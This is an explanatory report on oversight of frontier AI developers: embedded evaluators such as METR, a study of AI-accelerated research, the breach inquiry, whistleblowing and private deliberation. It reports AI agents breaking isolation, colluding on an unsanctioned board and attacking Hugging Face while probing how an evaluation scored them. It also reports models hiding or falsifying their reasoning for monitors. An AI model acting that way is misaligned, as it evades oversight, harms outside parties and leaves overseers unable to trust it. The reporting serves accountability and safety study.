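The safety laws mostly rely on documents that developers write about themselves. Embedded evaluators are supposed to examine the records behind those documents. They are the first step in the plan for pacing AI that Amodei published in September. He says they would check whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether its training methods produce well-behaved models. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace.

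### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

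The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (their basic design). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share the architecture, after internal approval, when a question about risk requires it.

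METR is allowed to publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was redacted.

Only METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of evaluator status, and the other evaluators have much weaker terms. Those at the lowest level study narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that Anthropic admits independent evaluators unless it gives the evaluators' names and levels.

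Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though developers give it access to their models and tokens for running them. No law requires Anthropic to host METR, so the company can presumably end the arrangement, subject to their contract. An outsider would want to know how much notice Anthropic must give, and whether METR could publish its own account of a dismissal.

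### Bank supervisors have powers that evaluators lack

Amodei cites banking as a precedent because regulators sometimes place supervisors inside large banks. The reasoning carries over well to AI developers, which, like large banks, know their own risks better than any outside observer. But Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect, and the biggest difference is what happens after an inspector finds a problem.

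Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and dean of law at the University of Wyoming, compared bank examiners with Amodei's evaluators in remarks to CNBC, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026) relays in Chinese. Examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force changes in its management and, in extreme cases, close it, while Amodei's evaluators can only investigate and report. Hill thinks that if a developer picks its evaluators, controls what they see and is free to ignore them, they look much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up on its own.

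Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for several developers, agrees that evaluators have no veto. He says they can still document a risk that the developer missed and force the developer to make an informed decision before release. A developer would struggle to claim California's good-faith exemption for a false statement about risk after an evaluator had warned it in writing.

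Evaluators also have one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings American law mostly keeps confidential. METR can publish its findings, so customers, investors and legislators can act on them even though METR can't. Anthropic's draft bill would also have given evaluators some power. Mowshowitz quotes Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that an independent evaluator's assessment should back the government's request that a court block a model.

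Hill acknowledges that bank supervisors failed to prevent major collapses, and that critics often accused them afterwards of having grown too close to the banks. Constant supervision is also expensive, which favours large companies over small competitors.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most substantial result of outside access so far is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that the study began before the embedded programme and is separate from it (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

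Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it received. It included:

- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks;
- historical figures on computing power and on the efficiency of training methods;
- staff numbers, and records of which people had contributed to which advances;
- the amount of code written across the company and in some research teams, and spending over time on running AI agents;
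- internal surveys, forecasts for a future model, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

The interviews covered a wide range of subjects agreed beforehand, but left out particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into a single index, the AECI, which is its version of an index by the research organisation Epoch AI. METR found that the AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

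METR's headline conclusion is a judgement that also draws on the other evidence. Most of the staff who worked on the study believe that Anthropic, as of October 2026, is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade. The staff wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. News accounts often shorten this to "twice as fast as a year ago", which replaces a 19-month average with a single moment, and some also leave out the restriction to well-specified tasks. METR is less certain how far the speed-up extends to messier work.

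Outsiders could hardly have found this by testing products. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, and that the underlying pace did not change. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that three of them finished training between July and October. The unreleased models also explain why METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had reported with its model Haiku 5.5.

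METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. Other possible causes include better ideas and more staff. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this figure very uncertain. METR thinks other causes mattered a great deal in late 2025. The researchers it interviewed said AI mostly helps people with their work and doesn't yet do much research on its own.

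Anthropic's employees gave much larger estimates. In informal Slack polls, those who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster to the same degree. If AI made half of the steps in developing a model 12 times as fast and didn't change the other half, development as a whole would be only 1.85 times as fast.

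METR's estimate may be too high if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. In the invented example, a normal earlier pace of 12 points a year would reduce the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.6. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check. But the estimate may be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated what new models can do in practice. METR saw no obstacle likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in the latest one.

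The finding is somewhat more credible because it surprised the people who made it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and for this study Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, gives METR's view that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible reading, and METR's researchers disagreed about it, so a second team might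 have reached a different estimate from the same data.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them because, he argues, the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worries METR. This is a serious argument, but it applies much more to Anthropic's methods than to how much its internal measures have changed. Knowing that some measure had grown by 60% would do little to help a rival speed up its research unless it also knew what Anthropic did. Kelsey Piper, a journalist, has suggested that Congress could subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz thinks legislators should ask for the full report. Either step would let legislators see the evidence too, without giving it to competitors.

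The embedded team has a stronger right to resist redactions than METR had in this study. Its first report should show whether the narrow redaction categories are narrow in practice, because facts about training and computing power are valuable to rivals and central to any estimate of pace.

### Does the study contradict Anthropic?

In September Anthropic had said it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. METR's "about twice as fast" doesn't necessarily contradict that statement, because it covers acceleration from every cause. If the pace went from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old pace, less than a doubling. METR also had data from models that finished training after Anthropic's statement. At the upper end of METR's range, however, AI's share alone would more than double the pace, so the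 study doesn't confirm Anthropic's statement.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless read the study as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Her reading is compatible with the September statement because the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, and AI need only be a plausible cause of it. Five days after METR published, Anthropic itself determined that it had met the threshold. The timing doesn't show whether outside pressure prompted that decision or Anthropic was about to make it anyway, but Anthropic's internal drafts would.

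### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

METR had earlier tried a different kind of access. In July, its *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* outlined the questions outsiders should answer when an AI agent misbehaves, the access they might need and how they should share the results. A month later, its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported on the agents that had attacked Hugging Face.

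METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could study the intrusion from its own side, but it couldn't read the agents' messages inside OpenAI. METR also judged that the agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation scored them, and less at stealing the answers.

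OpenAI published its own technical report on the breach, and because it owned the systems, it could presumably see at least as much as METR. But it couldn't supply a reading by people outside the company that had caused the breach. An outside reading matters most for motive, where the records leave room for interpretation and the company would prefer a harmless explanation. The inquiry still depended on OpenAI to hand over complete records, and it began with an incident that Hugging Face had made public. An evaluator with a permanent place inside the company could find incidents that no victim has noticed.

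### OpenAI's pledge and the White House accord

Altman promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, whose terms Mowshowitz sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
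| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only; a second, broader assessment awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

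These are useful projects with capable groups. Apollo's terms are fairly good on publication, since OpenAI can redact confidential information but can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable. But Mowshowitz concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge, and the terms support his conclusion. The assessors have no access to Slack, they can talk only to certain people, and their projects end soon. None of the four is meant to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is the first task on Amodei's list. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment.

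Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI recently fired, says he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Balesni may have a grievance, but anyone can compare the published terms with Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI said it fired the three for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. He fears the firings will discourage other staff from speaking openly to evaluators.

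OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's programme may well satisfy the accord, which suggests that the accord requires much less than Altman promised.

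Google and Meta have opened up less. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), both companies, like Anthropic and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some nonpublic information for a study of risks across the industry. This access was for that study only and did not include a standing team inside Google or Meta.

### Secrecy, dependence and capture

In September Amodei said that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that it reserved approval rights when evaluators were new to its work. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval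 over the full text of reports. The terms METR obtained ten days later are much better than the ones Reuters described, so the negotiations or the publicity seem to have helped.

The companies have reason to worry about their secrets, because an organisation that holds those of several frontier developers is an obvious target. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May others tried to reach internal data through a part of its network that it had accidentally exposed. The May attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses.

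However, some of the proposed protections would weaken the evaluators. Reuters says the parties discussed having a developer's employees watch the embedded teams. A researcher with doubts about a release would be unlikely to mention them in front of someone from management, and METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews. The parties also discussed barring evaluators from working at more than one developer at the same time. That would protect secrets, but an evaluator who depended on a single company would have more to fear from offending it.

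Dependence is a problem even without payment, because METR's most distinctive work requires the developers' consent and each developer chooses whom to admit. The best evidence that METR can resist this pressure is its record. In its May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the staff survey behind it for its small sample and its framing. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access. One such case doesn't rule out that METR held back other criticisms, but a developer looking for a compliant inspector would probably have chosen somebody else.

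Evaluators can also be captured through friendship and shared assumptions. Those who spend a year among Anthropic's staff may come to see the company's rivals the way the staff do. Rotating the team would reduce this risk, but it would also remove people who know where to look. Another partial remedy is for evaluators to say publicly when they disagree with redactions, because readers could then notice if the disagreements stopped.

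### Models and safeguards, or reasons for speed?

METR has the same access at Anthropic as the company's risk assessment teams, so what it learns about strategy depends on what those teams learn. The teams need to know what a model can do and which safeguards protect it, but they may not need to see board papers, the launch schedule or the chief executive's estimate of how far behind a rival is. METR's summary of the data for its November study mentions none of these, although it does include forecasts for a future model, which are close to planning material.

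The exclusion of legally privileged material could also matter here. Companies consult lawyers about most large decisions, particularly around a share offering, so a memo containing legal advice may also discuss why to release a model in March. If Anthropic withholds such memos in full as privileged, METR will not see the reasoning in them.

At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can test a claim about a model, but a claim such as "we moved the date forward because a rival was about to launch" is much harder to establish, because the only evidence may be what people remember. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can at least disclose that. The most promising arrangement is a follow-on study planned for early 2027, in which Transluce would receive information on how test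 results influence decisions to release models.

Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This restriction protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also stops METR from combining what it learns at Anthropic with what it learns at OpenAI. METR might eventually have staff inside both companies and still be unable to estimate the chance that a developer keeps its lead after slowing (*p* in the worked example), because that chance depends on both companies.

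Cotra (2026), writing in her own name in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of verifying and auditing is premature because developers rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could verify or falsify. Her point applies even more to claims about rivals. For example, METR can't confirm that Anthropic's estimate of its lead is honest if Anthropic has never written one down.

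Anthropic could fix part of this with little effort. Before each large training run or release, it could give the embedded team a dated memo with the planned schedule, its estimate of the gap to its nearest rivals, and its reasons for going ahead. METR could then publish whether the memo existed, whether the company's public explanation matched it, and whether the schedule later changed, without revealing the schedule. If METR had confirmed the original start date in a single sentence when the training delay was announced in November, it would have answered most of the critics.

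## What closed deliberation costs

Embedded evaluators may one day read a developer's internal memos about how fast to develop AI. For now, the public mostly learns of such discussions when somebody leaks them, resigns or sues. In 2023, people were already asking developers for a more direct account of them.

### The request of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Some weeks later, writers on an AI safety forum asked each developer to form a view on a pause and publish it, including its uncertainties, preferably with its leaders' endorsement. They hoped such statements would make coordination easier, since one company might say it would pause if another accepted certain terms. A developer that thought it wiser to stay silent for now could announce that and say when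 it would report back, which would have had almost no downside and left a dated record.

No developer appears to have answered in this form. Seven researchers and engineers at DeepMind had signed the call for a pause, but apparently nobody at Anthropic and at most one person at OpenAI had. At an event that April, Altman said that the call lacked technical nuance and that OpenAI wasn't then training GPT-5, but he didn't say what would make OpenAI pause.

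One reader of the request thought it might backfire. A company that answered too early would worry about looking slow to investors who didn't understand the danger, so it would publish something odd. It would then be more likely to stick to that position, even if it made no sense. The same reader wanted companies to answer the narrower question of when they would pause alone, with all the competitive pressure still in place. Karnofsky later wrote down some possible answers for Anthropic, but he keeps the document private.

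AI companies have dropped important positions they had published, though it was reasonable to fear that they would cling to such positions. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, and OpenAI's 2026 principles omit its earlier promise to assist a careful rival. Because the original positions were public, outsiders could see that something had changed.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X that drew more than 150 million views. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly.

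Readers of Anthropic's policy already knew that the company worried about less careful rivals. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon added that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped to justify pushing ahead. Overestimating the danger from rivals could change a developer's decision. In the worked example, slowing is safer above a *p* of 0.62 if a rival's lead carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and above 0.40 if it carries a 10% risk. A developer with a *p* of 0.5 that mistook a 10% risk for a 20% risk would hurry when slowing would be safer.

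Coxon had worked at both companies, and he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owns OpenAI equity. But he had spent only four months at Anthropic, and he worked on training models, not on strategy. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure would do in future. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure, not fake, and that he didn't think private companies should make such decisions alone.

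Two of Anthropic's research leaders supported part of his account. Hubinger agreed that staff sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. He added that Anthropic is trying its best, but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones.

Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also said it supported a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace releases. According to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".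 None of these statements addresses whether its staff exaggerate the danger from rivals, so outsiders have Coxon's impression but no company estimate to compare it with.

The public hears a skewed sample of views when it depends on people who leave. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 researchers think it exaggerates the danger from its rivals, and another 10 think it underestimates that danger. If only the first 10 resign in public, outsiders don't hear from the other group. People who leave also choose what to disclose, and readers choose what to pass on. Coxon's warning about extinction spread widest, but Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Fortune (2026) complained that posts like his leave the public "unsure what to do next". His remark about paranoia to a reporter the next day is much more useful for judging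 Anthropic's reasoning.

Outsiders learn almost nothing from some staff departures. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning of a world "in peril". Landymore's *Doom and Gloom* calls the letter "painfully devoid of specifics".

### Altman's staff meeting

In the week of Coxon's resignation, Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might pace its development, perhaps together with several other developers, though some might not agree. Ghaffary and Metz reported this for Bloomberg in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*, citing unnamed sources, and OpenAI declined to comment. Pachocki had publicly called for voluntary slowdowns a few days earlier, so the new information was that Altman was considering one for OpenAI and thought some rivals might refuse.

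The gist of the report is probably right, because thousands of employees could have contradicted a false account. Leaks from such meetings have also dealt with matters the public could soon check. For example, The Information had earlier learned from two people that Altman told staff OpenAI would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

But a paraphrase can easily lose the conditions attached to a statement. Readers of Bloomberg's account can't tell what OpenAI would do if some rivals refused, which is what a rival most needed to know before deciding whether to slow down. OpenAI had little to gain from confidentiality, since some 10,000 people were unlikely to keep a secret. It could have published the remarks in full, with any conditions Altman had in mind.

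### What the employee letter reveals

The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. It eventually gathered 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

Safety frameworks don't show how widely a company's staff share a concern. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early count by Andrew Trask, who compared the letter's signatures with each company's employee count on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The shares among researchers may well be higher, because the totals include staff in other roles.

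Some signatories added comments in their own names. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote that he had seen how the pace "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Neither comment shows that a company cut corners, but both are more candid than most corporate documents.

These names make the letter a more reliable source than any anonymous report. However, signing took little courage at a company whose chief executive had signed too, and the text doesn't call for anyone to slow down now. Mowshowitz thinks the wording is deliberately ambiguous to attract more signatures, and he approves of that choice. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom he quotes, objects that a reader may take "address emerging risks" to refer to models that break out of test environments,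 while a signatory means machines that replace humanity. The number of signatures therefore shows how many people accepted the wording, but not how many agree about when to slow down.

If a company's leaders discuss only among themselves when they would slow down, everyone else has to guess from phrases like "pacing the frontier", and employees may later discover that they and their leaders meant different things. This has already happened with Anthropic's commitment to pause, which some of its staff considered binding. The confusion seems to persist outside the company. In September City AM described Anthropic's policy as one that "sets out when to slow development", although since February the policy had required a delay in only two narrow circumstances. People choose employers, and supporters defend companies, partly because of what they believe about such commitments.

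### Two dozen unnamed sources

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future models internal and whether to train new ones at all. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

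Official documents had given a calmer picture. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had concluded in August that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Outsiders can't tell whether newer models had changed people's minds by November or some staff had disagreed with the report from the start. In its reply to Mills, Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

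Two dozen sources at two companies are unlikely to share one person's grudge. But LinkedIn listed about 16,000 employees at the two companies in July, so the sources would be roughly 0.15% of the staff even if all of them worked there. A sample that small can show that a debate exists, but not how many people are on each side.

Politicians nevertheless had to respond to the report. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. Casar's suggestion is the better starting point, because the right law depends on details that are unclear from the report. Requiring a licence for public releases would help if the danger comes from release. But if it comes from what a model does inside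 the company, a licence could leave the danger unchanged, or even increase it by encouraging developers to keep their strongest models for themselves.

After Coxon's post, the British politician Darren Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence. He noted that some people feared the end of humanity while others saw marketing hype, and concluded that "either way, governments must now step in". But the two problems need different remedies. Hype before a share offering is a matter for securities regulators, and a treaty would do little about it.

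Lawmakers may also be too confident that slowing is pointless. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The US government has its own information about China, but American companies know best how long a lead they have and how much of it a given delay would use up. If Coxon is right, they may exaggerate the threat from Chinese competitors.

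### Emails from OpenAI's early years

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, made much older reasoning public. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* quotes an email that Altman sent Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". When OpenAI launched that December, it told the public that the world would need a leading institution willing to put everyone's good above its own interest, and it didn't mention beating Google.

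In his email, Altman used an early form of the unilateral-slowing argument as a reason to enter the race. The email leaves out how a new competitor might affect Google's speed. A critic who had seen it in 2015 could have raised that question before anyone had spent much money. It became public only in late 2024, after OpenAI and Google had been competing for years.

Musk also misjudged the race. In early 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on a "path to certain failure relative to Google", as quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk didn't want OpenAI to seem like Microsoft's "marketing bitch"*. Later that year he told his co-founders that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately", according to WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026). Microsoft invested one billion dollars in 2019, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, before Google had a comparable public product. Musk's forecast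 proved badly wrong within five years, even though he had excellent access. Developers use such forecasts in deciding how fast to go, and outsiders can't tell how much to trust today's forecasts without seeing how earlier ones turned out.

The emails also show how readily people assume the worst about a rival. In 2016 Musk wrote that a victory for DeepMind would be "really bad news", because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Google had promised an ethics board when it bought DeepMind but never named its members, so the board could do little to reassure people. More openness might not have been enough to prevent suspicion, though. By 2017 Brockman and Sutskever feared that Musk wanted "absolute control", even though they were negotiating with him directly.

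These exhibits are better evidence of what people thought at the time than a resignation or an unnamed source. The people who wrote them weren't writing for the public, and each side in the lawsuit could submit what the other left out. But lawyers choose the emails that help their clients, and Musk owns a competitor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), the judge didn't want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on the merits.

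### Do leaders say different things in private?

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. In 2023, Leahy and Gabe, who advocate stopping the development of general AI, accused many company leaders of lying. They wrote that these leaders admit in private that a saner world would stop, but won't say so publicly because it would hurt them in the race.

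Some evidence supports the charge. A commenter on their post recalled that at a Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Altman answered by talking about jobs. After another witness objected that he hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Marks's remark about senior employees also fits the charge. At the 2026 trial, two former OpenAI board members testified to concerns about Altman's truthfulness, though their testimony doesn't show what he believes about extinction.

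However, Leahy and Gabe named no leader who had made such an admission. One reply to them pointed out that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 without deceiving anyone. Likewise, someone who wants a worldwide stop can honestly support a weaker policy that has a chance of passing. Another reply suggested that many people don't call for a stop because they don't want one. Leaders have also become much blunter in public since 2023, and Altman's private remarks to his staff in September closely resembled what he said publicly within days.

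The charge is therefore weaker than it was on the danger itself, but it is harder to dismiss on speed. A chief executive could tell the public that AI might kill everyone without revealing his belief that the company could safely wait three months. Nobody has shown that any leader has done this, but the public statements and leaks described here couldn't rule it out.

### The case for privacy

Developers have good reasons to deliberate in private. People who expect their words to become public write with lawyers and journalists in mind. An engineer may want to argue that the company should abandon its next model, and a colleague may want to defend the opposite view more strongly than she believes it, to test the argument. Both would be more careful if investors could read the exchange. Coxon's charge supports this defence, because if executives speak more frankly in private, a rule requiring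 their conversations to be published might end that frankness.

Experience at the US Federal Reserve suggests that publishing deliberations can discourage disagreement. In 1993 the members of its rate-setting committee learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman afterwards.

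Security is another reason to keep deliberation closed, because a frank discussion of whether to delay a training run may identify the weakest part of a company's defences, which could help a thief. Discussions of how fast to develop AI also contain trade secrets, such as launch dates and unannounced methods, and disclosing these could make rivals go faster.

Deliberating in private also makes it easier for a company to change its mind. Beliefs about AI go out of date quickly, and a company that publishes every provisional view will soon look inconsistent. Critics attacked Anthropic for withdrawing a promise that some rivals had never made, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that promising nothing is safest. Outsiders could reduce the reputational harm of changing position by treating a forecast revised for a stated reason differently from a broken promise.

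These are strong reasons to protect drafts and arguments, but weaker reasons to withhold conclusions. A developer could publish its decision, the range it assigned to *p* and the main objection it considered, without revealing who said what or how its models work. Most of the reasons also weaken with time. The Federal Reserve publishes minutes after three weeks and transcripts after five years. Software companies commonly disclose a flaw once they have fixed it. A launch date is no longer secret after the launch, and publishing a January 2026 assessment of rivals would do much less harm in 2028, when readers could also check its accuracy.

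### What employees are free to say

Employees can now criticise their companies more freely than they could a few years ago. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which ban criticism of the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and released most former employees from the agreements. Coxon could therefore criticise OpenAI publicly while still holding equity in it. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and said it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. It promised in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such clauses to discourage people from raising those concerns.

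A confidentiality agreement may leave a former employee free to call the company reckless but not to publish the memo that shows why. This may partly explain why resignation letters contain so many warnings with so few facts to support them. Current staff also risk their jobs, like the three safety researchers OpenAI fired.

Whistleblower laws override such agreements in some cases:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
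|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A suspected breach of the law | Government agencies, certain people inside the company |
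| US Sarbanes–Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies | Suspected fraud against investors | Federal agencies, Congress, a supervisor |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers in the EU | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company or an authority, and in some cases the public |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to let these safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company, and to give them monthly updates on the company's response. As a pretraining researcher, Coxon probably wouldn't have been among the employees the act protects, and a post on X isn't a report to any of the recipients it lists. The EU directive does protect people who go public, but generally only if the company and the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

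Racing isn't illegal, which limits all four laws. Suppose an employee finds an internal estimate that the nearest rival is a year behind, while the company tells the public that it can't wait even a month. She could report this if the company had misled investors or broken California's law by making a false statement about catastrophic risk. Otherwise she would probably have to keep quiet or break her confidentiality agreement.

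## Whether openness between rivals slows a race

Rivals read whatever a developer publishes for the public, so openness can also change the race. One developer may relax on learning that its nearest rival is far behind, while another may hurry on learning that a rival has almost caught up. Much depends on what the developer reveals:

- **Capability:** how good its models are, including unreleased ones, and how soon it expects better ones.
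- **Intentions:** what it plans to do, and how it would respond if a rival slowed down or sped up.
- **Compliance:** whether it is keeping a promise, such as a promise not to start a training run before a certain date.

### Knowing who is ahead

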